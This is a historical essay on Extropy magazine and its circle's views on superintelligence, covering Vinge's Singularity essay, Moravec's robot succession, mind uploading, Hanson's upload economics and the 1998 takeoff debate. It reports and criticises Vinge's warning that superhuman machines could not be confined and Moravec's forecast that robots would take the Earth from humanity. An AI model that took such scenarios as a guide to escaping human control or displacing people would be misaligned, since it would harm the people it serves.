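# Extropy magazine on machine superintelligence and Vinge's technological singularity

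## The magazine, its optimism and Vinge's 1993 essay

*Extropy* was an American magazine about the future of technology and humanity. Max More and Tom Bell founded it in 1988, and it ran for 17 issues before print publication ended in 1996. Its writers were transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including those on intelligence. More and several of his contributors looked forward to superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human, whether a machine, an enhanced person or a network. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that such minds would appear within thirty years and end the human era. He called this event the Singularity. His prediction only partly fitted the philosophy of progress that the magazine had already developed.

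### The magazine and its circle

The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described More as a 30-year-old from Bristol and the group's prime mover. He had signed the early issues with his original name, Max T. O'Connor. Bell used the pen name T. O. Morrow. According to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, Morrow coined the word "extropy" in January 1988 for the forces that oppose entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined a system's extropy as its intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Nobody can measure this quantity, and the Institute came to describe the word as a metaphor for a set of values.

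The magazine's first subtitle was "Vaccine For Future Shock". The later one was "Journal of Transhumanist Thought", according to Deku-shrub's *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017). Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page, lists the contents of issues 2 to 17. They include articles on nanotechnology, digital cash, private law and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), as well as a long series by Simon D. Levy on neural networks and related kinds of computing, which ran from issue 4 to issue 13. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, More and Morrow named libertarian politics among the magazine's topics in the first issue. The Observer (1995) described a gathering in a Culver City apartment as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

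Two other institutions grew up around the magazine, Extropy Institute and the Extropians email list. The institute, a non-profit led by More, gives 1988 as its founding year, probably counting from the start of the magazine. However, an item titled "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches" appeared in issue 9, which came out between a 1991 issue and a 1993 issue. More (1996) recalled in a message to the list's subscribers that the list, where readers and writers argued, began in August 1991. Most people who thought of themselves as Extropians never met another one and took part only through the list. It outlived the print run, and the group's fullest debate on Vinge took place there and in the comments Hanson (1998) collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, two years after the last issue.

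### Progress without fixed limits

More set out the group's shared outlook in a short statement of principles, which he kept revising. The magazine printed versions in issues 6, 9 and 11. Version 2.6, More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996), has five headings. "Boundless Expansion" means seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. "Self-Transformation" means improving one's mind and body through reasoning and experiment, and eventually through changes to the brain. The other three are "Dynamic Optimism", "Intelligent Technology" and "Spontaneous Order".

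In the Principles, More listed artificial intelligence as just one of a dozen or so technologies that would speed up the transformation of human life, between fast electronic communications and neuroscience. He expected people to "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually merge with them. The result would be posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them that have passed ordinary human limits. One way to become posthuman was uploading, copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer that then runs it. Ralph Merkle and others wrote whole articles about it for the magazine. More called for careful and cautious development of powerful technologies. But machines that people are going to merge with do not look much like rivals, and the Principles contain little about a mind that stays separate from its makers.

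The magazine's optimism was also a way of reasoning. More's essay "Dynamic Optimism" appeared in issue 8. Pavel Šuchmann's Czech translation, More's *Dynamický optimismus* (1998), appears to follow that early text, with its eight marks of the optimist, although More (1997) had already rewritten the essay with twelve. More defined dynamic optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude to what individuals and groups can do. The mark that matters most for superintelligence is the questioning of limits. In More's account, an optimist tests every claim that something is impossible and accepts it only if there is an iron-clad proof, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Even then, the optimist looks closely at what the proof covers. For instance, one can accept the second law of thermodynamics and still reject the unproven inference that endless life and thought are impossible.

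More distinguished this attitude from faith, which he defined as a conviction held without evidence, or against evidence that the person cannot answer. In his view, a believer waits for God or some other outside power to deliver the good future, while a dynamic optimist expects to bring it about by effort and treats a doubtful theory as a working hypothesis. More admitted that the two attitudes are not sharply separated and that Extropians could slip into faith. To counter this, he recommended regularly reviewing one's goals and methods and getting criticism from other people with an Extropian outlook. He thought that testing ideas on a group that rejects one's goals, or cannot understand them, was neither encouraging nor instructive.

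That last piece of advice is a weak point, because critics who share a goal are good at finding faults in the means but less likely to ask whether the goal is dangerous. The group's slang had a similar bias. In 1993 David Krieger, who conducted many of the magazine's interviews, coined "disasterbation" for idle fantasies about catastrophe that ignore how likely it is or how people might prevent it. That definition excludes warnings that come with probabilities and remedies, but the word also gave readers an easy way to dismiss warnings.

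### Order that nobody designs

The principle of spontaneous order shaped the magazine's view of AI more directly. In *Order Without Orderers*, an essay in issue 7, More (1991) drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek to distinguish planned from unplanned order. Somebody plans the order in a car or a computer program, whereas the order in a language, a species or a market arises because many separate parts follow certain rules. Planned order can be no more complex than its planner can grasp, a limit that unplanned order does not have. More's main example was the market, where much of what producers know is tacit, so they could not report it to a central planner. Prices pass on the effects of that knowledge without anyone having to put it into words.

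He then applied the idea to minds. The brain has no central processor, and More followed the AI researcher Marvin Minsky in treating thought as the joint product of many specialised "agents". He therefore expected little from rule-based AI, in which programmers write out the steps of reasoning, and much more from neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of their connections in response to feedback. As these networks grew, it would become harder to tell which components had contributed to a success. More took up a proposal by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler for "agoric" computing, in which pieces of software trade with one another and bid for memory and storage, so that competition rewards the useful components. He thought these methods would help to coordinate self-organising artificial intelligences, and that people would eventually build thinkers faster and more powerful than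 any that nature had produced.

In this picture no one specifies the finished mind in advance, and More was comfortable with that. He gave the example of an artificial ecosystem whose creators have no idea what life forms it will produce and expect only that some will be useful. Someone worried about control would see a hazard in the same example. More likewise wanted to abolish the laws that restrict experiments with transformative technologies, and to leave individuals free to alter themselves so long as they did not interfere with anyone else's development. He expected the change to be gradual. Most people would at first keep a roughly human body, and exotic new forms would spread slowly as cultures worked out norms for them.

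### Vinge's argument

Vinge expected faster change. He presented his essay at VISION-21, a symposium held on March 30 and 31, 1993, and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly changed version came out in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. The abstract of the symposium version, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts that we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after.

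Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four routes to that result:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

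All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

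Vinge recognized that a hardware trend is little help in predicting when anyone will know how to write the software. He thought the programming would involve false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described how the forecast might fail altogether. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the practicality of machine minds. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the machines of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off soon after 2000, and the world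 would have very powerful computers, but none that ever became self-aware.

If superhuman minds did arrive, Vinge expected progress to become much faster. He argued that animals adapt to new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, because each solution has to be tested in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of different actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations even faster would outpace humans as humans outpace animals, and it could also work on designing better minds.

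This last step comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The argument assumes, though Good's passage does not say so, that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Vinge complained that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences, and warned that nobody could reliably confine such machines.

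Before Vinge used the word "singularity", the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of inventions that they never properly absorbed. He chose the word to mark a point at which old models stop working and "a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers noticed it first, he wrote, because when they tried to extrapolate they kept running into an opaque wall that was moving closer to the present.

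To explain why the wall is opaque, Vinge distinguished two types of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak type.

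Vinge described the pace of the change vividly but not very precisely. He wrote that it might surprise even the researchers themselves, and he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Later writers used "hard takeoff" for a transition too fast for people to respond to, and "soft takeoff" for one slow enough to allow a response. Max More eventually proposed "surge" as an alternative to "singularity", meaning a strong but continuous acceleration of progress.

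Much of the essay concerns intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intelligence with computers, drugs or biology rather than building a separate artificial mind. Vinge complained that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project. Yet every improvement in finding and sharing information already amplifies intelligence in some sense, often without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. IA also seemed easier to him than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, and adding to that mind should take less understanding than making one from nothing. He proposed that mixed teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, that software designers treat a working group as a single combined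 organism, and that researchers give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of everything on his list.

Vinge did not want anyone to drop AI research, since he expected advances in AI and intelligence amplification (IA) to help each other. He had hoped to show that IA was also safer, but concluded that he could not. IA was the part of the essay closest to More's creed, in which More had called for neurological augmentation and the merging of people with their technology.

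### The word "singularity" in the magazine

Readers of *Extropy* may well have met the word "singularity" before 1993. The magazine ran glossaries of new terms, titled "Futique Neologisms", in issues 7, 8 and 9. More (2001) later posted a compiled glossary to the email list and noted that most of its terms had first appeared in *Extropy*. The entry for "singularity" has no issue number, but it credits Vinge and gives the year 1986, seven years before the NASA symposium. It defines a singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so much that no one can reliably conceive what lies beyond it. Nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading would drive this acceleration.

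This idea is milder than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay. There, superhuman intelligence causes the break and defines the term, whereas here AI is one cause among four. The development is also "ours" and "self-guided", which fits More's philosophy of self-transformation far better than it fits a runaway process that nobody steers. In both versions, what comes after the break can't be predicted.

Two titles on Reboil's list contain the word "singularity". Michael Price's article on traversable wormholes in issue 11 has "A Post-Singularity Phase Change" in its subtitle, and the second part of David Krieger's interview with David Ross, in issue 13, is called "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". Neither title explains the term, so the editors presumably expected readers to recognise it. The list shows no article devoted to Vinge's essay. Issue 1 is missing from the list, but it came out five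 years before the essay. However, the list may be incomplete in other ways, and it gives only general headings for editorials and news pages, which could include comments on Vinge.

More presented the Singularity as an opinion that some members held. In version 2.6 of the Principles, he wrote that accelerating development was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a time so different from the present, and changing so fast, that no one could accurately foresee life beyond it. The Vinge works on that document's reading list are both fiction, *True Names* and "The Ungoverned". When More revised the passage in 1998, he kept the sentence about accelerating development but removed the mention of the Singularity.

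## Superhuman minds as humanity's descendants or as our future selves

The *Extropy* contributors who looked forward to superhuman minds disagreed about whose minds they would be. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over from humanity as children take over from their parents. His hope depends on whether humanity can live on in its machines. Others hoped to become superhuman themselves, at first with better tools and drugs and later by uploading, which would achieve this only if a person can live on in a copy. Both hopes also raise the question of what would happen to people who cannot or will not take part.

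### Moravec's robots inherit the universe

*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), which the magazine printed in issue 10 the following year, began by noting that machines had already travelled farther into space than people, whose bodies are badly suited to living anywhere but Earth. Moravec argued that as robots became smarter over the coming decades, organisations of them would spread outward and rework whatever they occupied. At first they could grow by claiming untouched territory. As that ran out, success would depend on getting more use out of the matter and space they already held.

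Moravec considered computation the most refined use of matter. He compared this refinement to the miniaturisation that had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Eventually, every piece of the inhabited universe would store or process something useful, a result he called a cyberspace. He estimated that storing a human brain takes less than 10¹⁵ bits. A body and its surroundings take a thousand times more, so a city of a million people needs about 10²⁴ bits. At a hundred atoms per bit, the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could store 10³⁰ such cities, far more than there are stars in the visible universe.

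The argument holds only if competition never eases. One dominant group, or several groups under a treaty, could decide to leave a planet alone, and Moravec does not consider either possibility in his essay.

Programs and uploaded people would share this cyberspace and earn a living in a market, paying for memory and processing time with discoveries, brokerage or art. Those that earned too little would shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Moravec thought a human mind would do badly there. People begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours without sensation, so an uploaded person would need a simulated body and would have to see every transaction as something familiar, such as accounting entries as coins. He compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, the person could drop the simulated body and then buy faster replacements for one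 mental process after another. The resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but Moravec conceded that it would no longer be human in any sense, so in his account uploading only postpones the succession.

Moravec offered a consolation. The minds of the far future would be as remote from our concerns as we are from those of bacteria, but they might occasionally think about us, as we do about bacteria. A powerful enough mind could recall a person in such detail that he or she would be alive again inside a simulation. Such minds would replay all of human history many times using a tiny fraction of their effort, and Moravec thought we are almost certainly living in a replay now. This is a strange kind of survival, because the people in the replay have no say in it, and he allowed that a mind might change the story for artistic effect.

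Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gave a timetable. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, which put that power less than fifty years away. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Years | Million instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
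|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving about and handling objects in ordinary buildings |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating a task before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning and understanding language |

Programs have since learned to reason and use language ahead of this timetable.

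Moravec expected the early decades to be good for people. Robots would do nearly all the work and few people could live on wages, so voters would tax the robot-run companies to pay everybody a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Anyone who wanted to grow beyond broad human limits would have to leave Earth and give up the vote, police protection and legal standing as a human, in return for a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. There, the emigrants, along with machines that had outlived their parent companies, would redesign themselves as they liked. Neighbours would probably consume any that fell behind, taking their matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thought people who left Earth too late might routinely be consumed too.

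In interviews Moravec was blunter about those who never left. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt reported Moravec's view that robots would do every job better than people by about 2040. Machines evolving in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes, and humanity would not last long after that. Moravec thought this was at least 50 percent likely and expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

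He did not mind, mainly because he saw the robots as "a continuation of us". He thought their arrival would be no more an extinction than the birth of a new generation of children, and that they would keep many of our values because they had grown out of our programming. He also told Platt that people with Stone Age brains were already unhappy in cities full of strangers, and that sooner or later an unchanged humanity would face a disaster it could not survive. He thought, too, that the human "soap opera" had already played out most of its interesting scenarios.

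The comparison with children works only if the robots inherit our values, and Moravec's account makes this doubtful. In *The Age of Robots*, the laws that people build into companies become less important once the machines leave Earth and start altering themselves. Selection then determines which principles spread. Moravec expected decency to last because a good reputation is valuable to very long-lived beings. By that reasoning, though, decency would last only as long as it benefits the machines, regardless of the values they inherited.

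When Platt asked about the rights of people who do not want this future, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. He compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder. He also said that nobody would be forced, since people could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot and later whether to upgrade it. But buying a robot to clean the floors does not mean agreeing to the end of the species, which would also include people who never bought one. Other critics were harsher, including Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who called Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

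### Raising human intelligence

More wanted people to become superhuman themselves. His essay "Technological Self-Transformation: Expanding Personal Extropy" appeared in the same issue as Moravec's. Its ideal was Nietzsche's Übermensch, a higher type of human being. As quoted in Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), More insisted that this figure "is not the blond beast and plunderer" and would be benevolent from an excess of health and self-confidence. More's later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by Humanity+, cites his 1993 writing, probably this essay, for "morphological freedom", meaning freedom of bodily form.

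The magazine covered more modest ways of raising intelligence throughout its run. Reboil lists an article on psychedelics and mind expansion in issue 3, More's review of *Smart Pills* in issue 7, and Levy's "Logical Languages: A Path to Posthuman Rationality?" in issue 12. Issues 14 to 16 had columns on Prozac and melatonin, and issue 16 also covered memory improvement and "intelligent assistants".

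More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted two of the magazine's more detailed proposals, one by the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko and one by Ralph Merkle. Chislenko's article, from issue 16 in 1996, describes software that filters what a person reads, sees and hears. Email programs already sorted and formatted messages, and he thought they could also translate between jargons, shorten a text for a particular reader, or reveal more of it to an expert. Similar filters could work on sight and hearing. A filter might make something of interest in a crowded scene flash long enough to catch the person's attention, but too briefly for the person to realise why. Others could put a warning label on a radioactive box or a red aura around an angry person. The equipment would be a computer terminal at first, then a headset and finally a brain implant.

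This is the sort of intelligence amplification that Vinge thought easier than AI, but Chislenko did not expect people to stay in charge of it. As software took over more of the brain's work of handling meaning, people would benefit from a system they understood less and less. They would help guide it for a while, but after that only they would care about their part in evolution. Chislenko's path starts with mail filters but leads to a future close to Moravec's. Chislenko also saw that people could use the filters to manipulate one another. He called safeguards "more than important" but proposed none, arguing that any adequate plan would be too long for his contemporaries to read.

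### Merkle's estimate of the machine

In issue 11, Merkle argued briefly that uploading is possible. The brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and a computer can model those laws. A big enough computer can therefore model a brain if it is given a detailed description of that brain.

Merkle first estimated how many bits it would take to describe the brain atom by atom, the most wasteful method. Recording the position and type of one atom takes about 100 bits, and the brain has somewhat over 10²⁶ atoms, so the total is about 10²⁸ bits. Describing larger units takes far fewer bits. A whole protein takes only about 150, because its type fixes the arrangement of its thousands of atoms. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each takes 100 bits, the total drops to 10¹⁷.

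The psychologist Thomas Landauer had used a different method and reached a much smaller number. He reviewed experiments on how much people remembered of texts, pictures, music and nonsense syllables, and found that they retained about two bits per second whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits. To be safe, Merkle chose 10¹⁸, which is enough for every neuron, synapse and nerve impulse, and a thousand times more than Moravec had allowed.

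He estimated the speed in three ways:

- If 10¹⁵ synapses each fire about ten times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second.
- The retina performs about 10¹⁰ additions per second, and the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴.
- The brain spends perhaps 10 watts on useful computation, and moving a nerve impulse one millimetre, roughly the distance between synapses, uses about 3.2 × 10⁻¹² joules. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3 × 10¹² operations per second.

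Merkle thought the true value was towards the low end but again used the highest figure, 10¹⁶. He expected a computer of that capacity to fit into a cubic centimetre in the early twenty-first century.

Getting the description is harder. The only methods he knew of would destroy the brain, so he suggested waiting until the person was legally dead. Anyone who died before the technology was ready could be preserved by cryonics until then, a wait he put at only a few decades. All of this assumes that a model of synapses and impulses leaves out nothing important, and calculating storage and speed cannot show whether that is true.

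### Whether the copy is the same person

Merkle tried to settle whether an upload is still the same person by comparing the changes uploading causes with those a brain ordinarily undergoes. No model would match the original's behaviour forever, but temperature, cosmic rays and last night's dinner also change a brain's behaviour, and a person can lose tens of thousands of neurons without noticing. If uploading changes someone's behaviour less than a beer or a night's sleep does, he saw little reason to say that it has destroyed the person. As a further test, he proposed that outsiders should be unable to tell the difference and that the upload, when asked, should say it is still the same person.

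This is good evidence that the model is accurate, but an accurate model would give the same answer even if the original were still alive. *The Issue of Personal Identity*, an introduction for people curious about uploading, begins with John Locke's criterion that you are the same person as whoever had the thoughts you remember. An upload seems to meet this criterion. But so would two uploads of the same brain, and they could hardly both be the original person, since they would go on to lead separate lives.

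Moravec proposed a gradual transfer, which would leave no original to compete with the copy. According to Platt, he suggested in high school that a person's neurons could be replaced one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. That point is hard to identify, but this does not prove that nothing has changed, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald.

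The magazine had already covered some of this, with David Justin Ross on uploading consciousness in issue 9 and J. Storrs Hall on identity in issue 10. Philosophers have not settled the questions since. Walker (2011) argued in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the older thought experiments in which a person moves to a new body. This gives some support to defenders of uploading, although those cases are also in dispute. The doubt matters most to a healthy person considering letting a machine take his or her brain apart, because someone already legally dead and frozen has less to lose.

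### Hanson's economics of copying

The economist Robin Hanson could leave open whether uploads have feelings, because his economic analysis depends only on how they behave. In *If Uploads Come First*, from issue 13, Hanson (1994) pointed out that an upload must act as if it has feelings, because it acts like the original person, and that many people would therefore believe it does.

Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks. Uploading might come first because it requires much less understanding. Programmers can move, or "port", software to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Similarly, researchers would need a good model of how each small part of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, responds to its neighbours. They would then record the state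 and connections of every part in one particular brain and run the model on a computer, without having to know why the result was intelligent. AI has since advanced much faster than brain modelling, so uploads now look unlikely to come first, but Hanson noted that people should prepare for AI in the same way.

Uploads could run fast and live in tiny bodies. He calculated that an upload 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times faster than a person. But he thought copying would matter most. A child takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of a skilled worker can start immediately, so the population could grow as fast as factories made new brains and bodies and somebody paid for them.

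Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to be copied whenever the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Even if most uploads refused to be copied on these terms, a few who agreed would be enough to drive wages down to the lowest level any of them would accept.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 1,000 contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each and that clients always spend the same total, $100 million. One lawyer uploads. Each copy of her needs $10,000 a year for loan payments and $10,000 for running costs and a modest life, which she considers worth having. Copying then continues until the wage falls to $20,000, when clients can employ 5,000 lawyers, perhaps all of them copies of her. The clients get five times as much legal work for their money, and the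 lenders collect $50 million a year. The other 999 lawyers must accept $20,000 or leave the trade. Even if they owned all the loans, they would receive only about $50,000 each from them, half their old pay.

The growth would stop when almost no capable upload thought further copies worth making, or when wages could no longer keep a copy running. Hanson expected the reluctance to make copies to fade before wages fell that low. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little, and those people's copies would soon make up most of the population. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour uploads who gave up luxuries that did not make them more productive and who regarded the deletion of a failed copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

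He did not think this made the copies victims, because they would prefer many poorer selves to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. The comparison is fair for the first upload who makes that choice, but it is less convincing later, since lenders would have picked the copies because they agree to hard terms.

Total wealth would rise, so in principle almost everyone could gain. Ordinary people who owned shares in many kinds of business, including the firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. People with nothing to sell but their labour would lose. Hanson advised readers to save more, spread their investments and, if possible, exchange part of their future wages for shares. If voters demanded action, he preferred to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploading, because some country would develop it anyway. He also thought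 that delay would increase inequality, because computers would be cheaper and faster by the time uploading arrived, and copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job.

### The people left behind

On these terms, lenders would pay to upload anyone who had skills that promised a good return and was willing to live as one copy among many, so uploading would not require wealth. Someone who refused to upload but owned a good range of assets would leave what Hanson called "a rich but marginalized lineage". Someone with neither assets nor saleable skills would depend on the tax, and Hanson admitted that political systems had often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

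Goertzel, an AI researcher who had known Chislenko well, thought that the movement cared too little about such people. His main evidence was a 1993 exchange between Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Moravec said that the social effects of his robots hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery objected to comparing people at the bottom of society with failed reptile species, Moravec said that he would make that comparison. Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and that More's benevolent Übermensch was evidence against his view. But he found the benevolence "oddly understated", and asked why Extropians wrote so little about how the wealth from unrestricted technology would reach the poor if they really believed it would.

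He had also tried the argument on the Extropians list around 1995 or 1996, suggesting that compassion was an ethical universal and that human dealings were more than economic. He remembered getting some abuse and a few passionate refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand in a single thread, after which the list returned to its earlier topics.

The charge fits the remark to Dery better than it fits the group. In the same year, Moravec published his plan for a pension from birth, although it would last only as long as the robots left the Earth alone. More and Vita-More later cautioned that his forecasts might not reflect those of other transhumanists. Hanson had explained in the magazine how wider ownership or a tax might spread the gains to the losers. He noted in a footnote that, if each copy were counted separately, the uploads would be the poor, and they would be paying the tax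 to people richer than themselves.

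## Would superintelligence arrive suddenly, and could anyone foresee the result?

Moravec expected people to have decades to get used to robots, and Hanson told readers to prepare for uploads by saving and buying shares. Such advice would help little if superhuman minds transformed the world within days of appearing, as Vinge thought they might. The group's debate on his essay was mainly about whether change would come that fast and whether anyone could predict what superhuman minds would do.

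The magazine had already shown an interest in dates by publishing "Future Forecasts" in issue 15 (1995). Maxwell Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) introduced his review of predictions that Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other Extropians made in 1995. His examples were indefinite lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce, not AI. In any case, knowing when the first superhuman mind would appear would not tell us how fast the world would change afterwards.

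### The 1998 discussion

Hanson organised the debate because, as he wrote in *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), conversations about the Singularity rarely went deep enough into any one topic to make progress. He therefore confined it to Vinge's version of the idea. According to his announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, including More and Chislenko from the magazine, the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Moravec also received invitations but did not contribute. Vinge answered the thirteen's *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), and from 6 to 19 September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list.

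Extropy Online, the magazine's web version, announced that it had published the debate's comments, Vinge's replies and a selection of the list posts. More and Vita-More reprinted eight of the comments in *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point concerned speed, which Hanson considered the central issue because most thoughtful people would grant that such changes might happen over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years.

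### Computers that design computers

Vinge still based his case for a sudden arrival on the analogy from his 1993 essay, that computers would outpace human thought as human thought outpaces natural selection. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. History did not seem to support this. Progress had become much faster over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although brains ran no faster. Computers had since sped up enormously without much effect on the pace of progress.

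The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested an explanation in one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Finney thought computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. If they came to have thousands and then millions of times humanity's computing power, and solved problems as skilfully as people do, the effect could be huge. Hanson replied that present trends implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, or growth of about 41 percent a year. That would astonish economists, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

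Hanson thought that the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's strongest advocates of a fast Singularity. In his essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky supposed that computer speeds double every two years while people do the designing. Around 2035, computers match the human brain and take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, and the following two years' worth in six months. The total time is

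2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If a doubling ends *t* years after the start, speed at that point is 4/(4 − *t*) times its original value. It has doubled after two years, quadrupled after three and risen eightfold after three and a half. At four years the denominator is zero, which makes this a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of thought. If each one needs 1.5 times as much as the one before, the series still has a finite sum, but the total is eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years, as it did when people were in charge. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows down.

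Hanson argued in his comment that the work was likely to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, so further years of study bring smaller gains. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips had also become harder to design, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up.

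On the list, he added that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He said nobody would expect that time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, pointed out that the loop Yudkowsky described already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have designed it without the earlier chips. The result was exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive.

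Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying he had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He agreed that nobody could justify extending the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he called the projection pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), quantum computing, and any improvement in the quality of thought rather than its speed. He argued that the human record is no longer a guide once a technology improves the minds that develop it. This is a fair reply to Hanson's historical examples, in which the designers' brains stayed much the same, but a weaker one to Sullivan's, in which the tools did improve.

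Yudkowsky thought that, given computing power equal to a brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He based that last estimate on what he called an amateur's grasp of very fast hardware, not on a model.

In a June 1998 paper, summarized in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson modelled a world economy with a slow and a fast mode of growth. People's impatience to consume limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in the fast mode. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward only if it greatly raised the return on even the worst investment project in the world, so it would have to improve almost every kind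 of capital.

### A Surge instead of a Singularity

More was sure that someone would eventually build AI as intelligent as people, but in his comment he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that it would then change everything within a few weeks at most.

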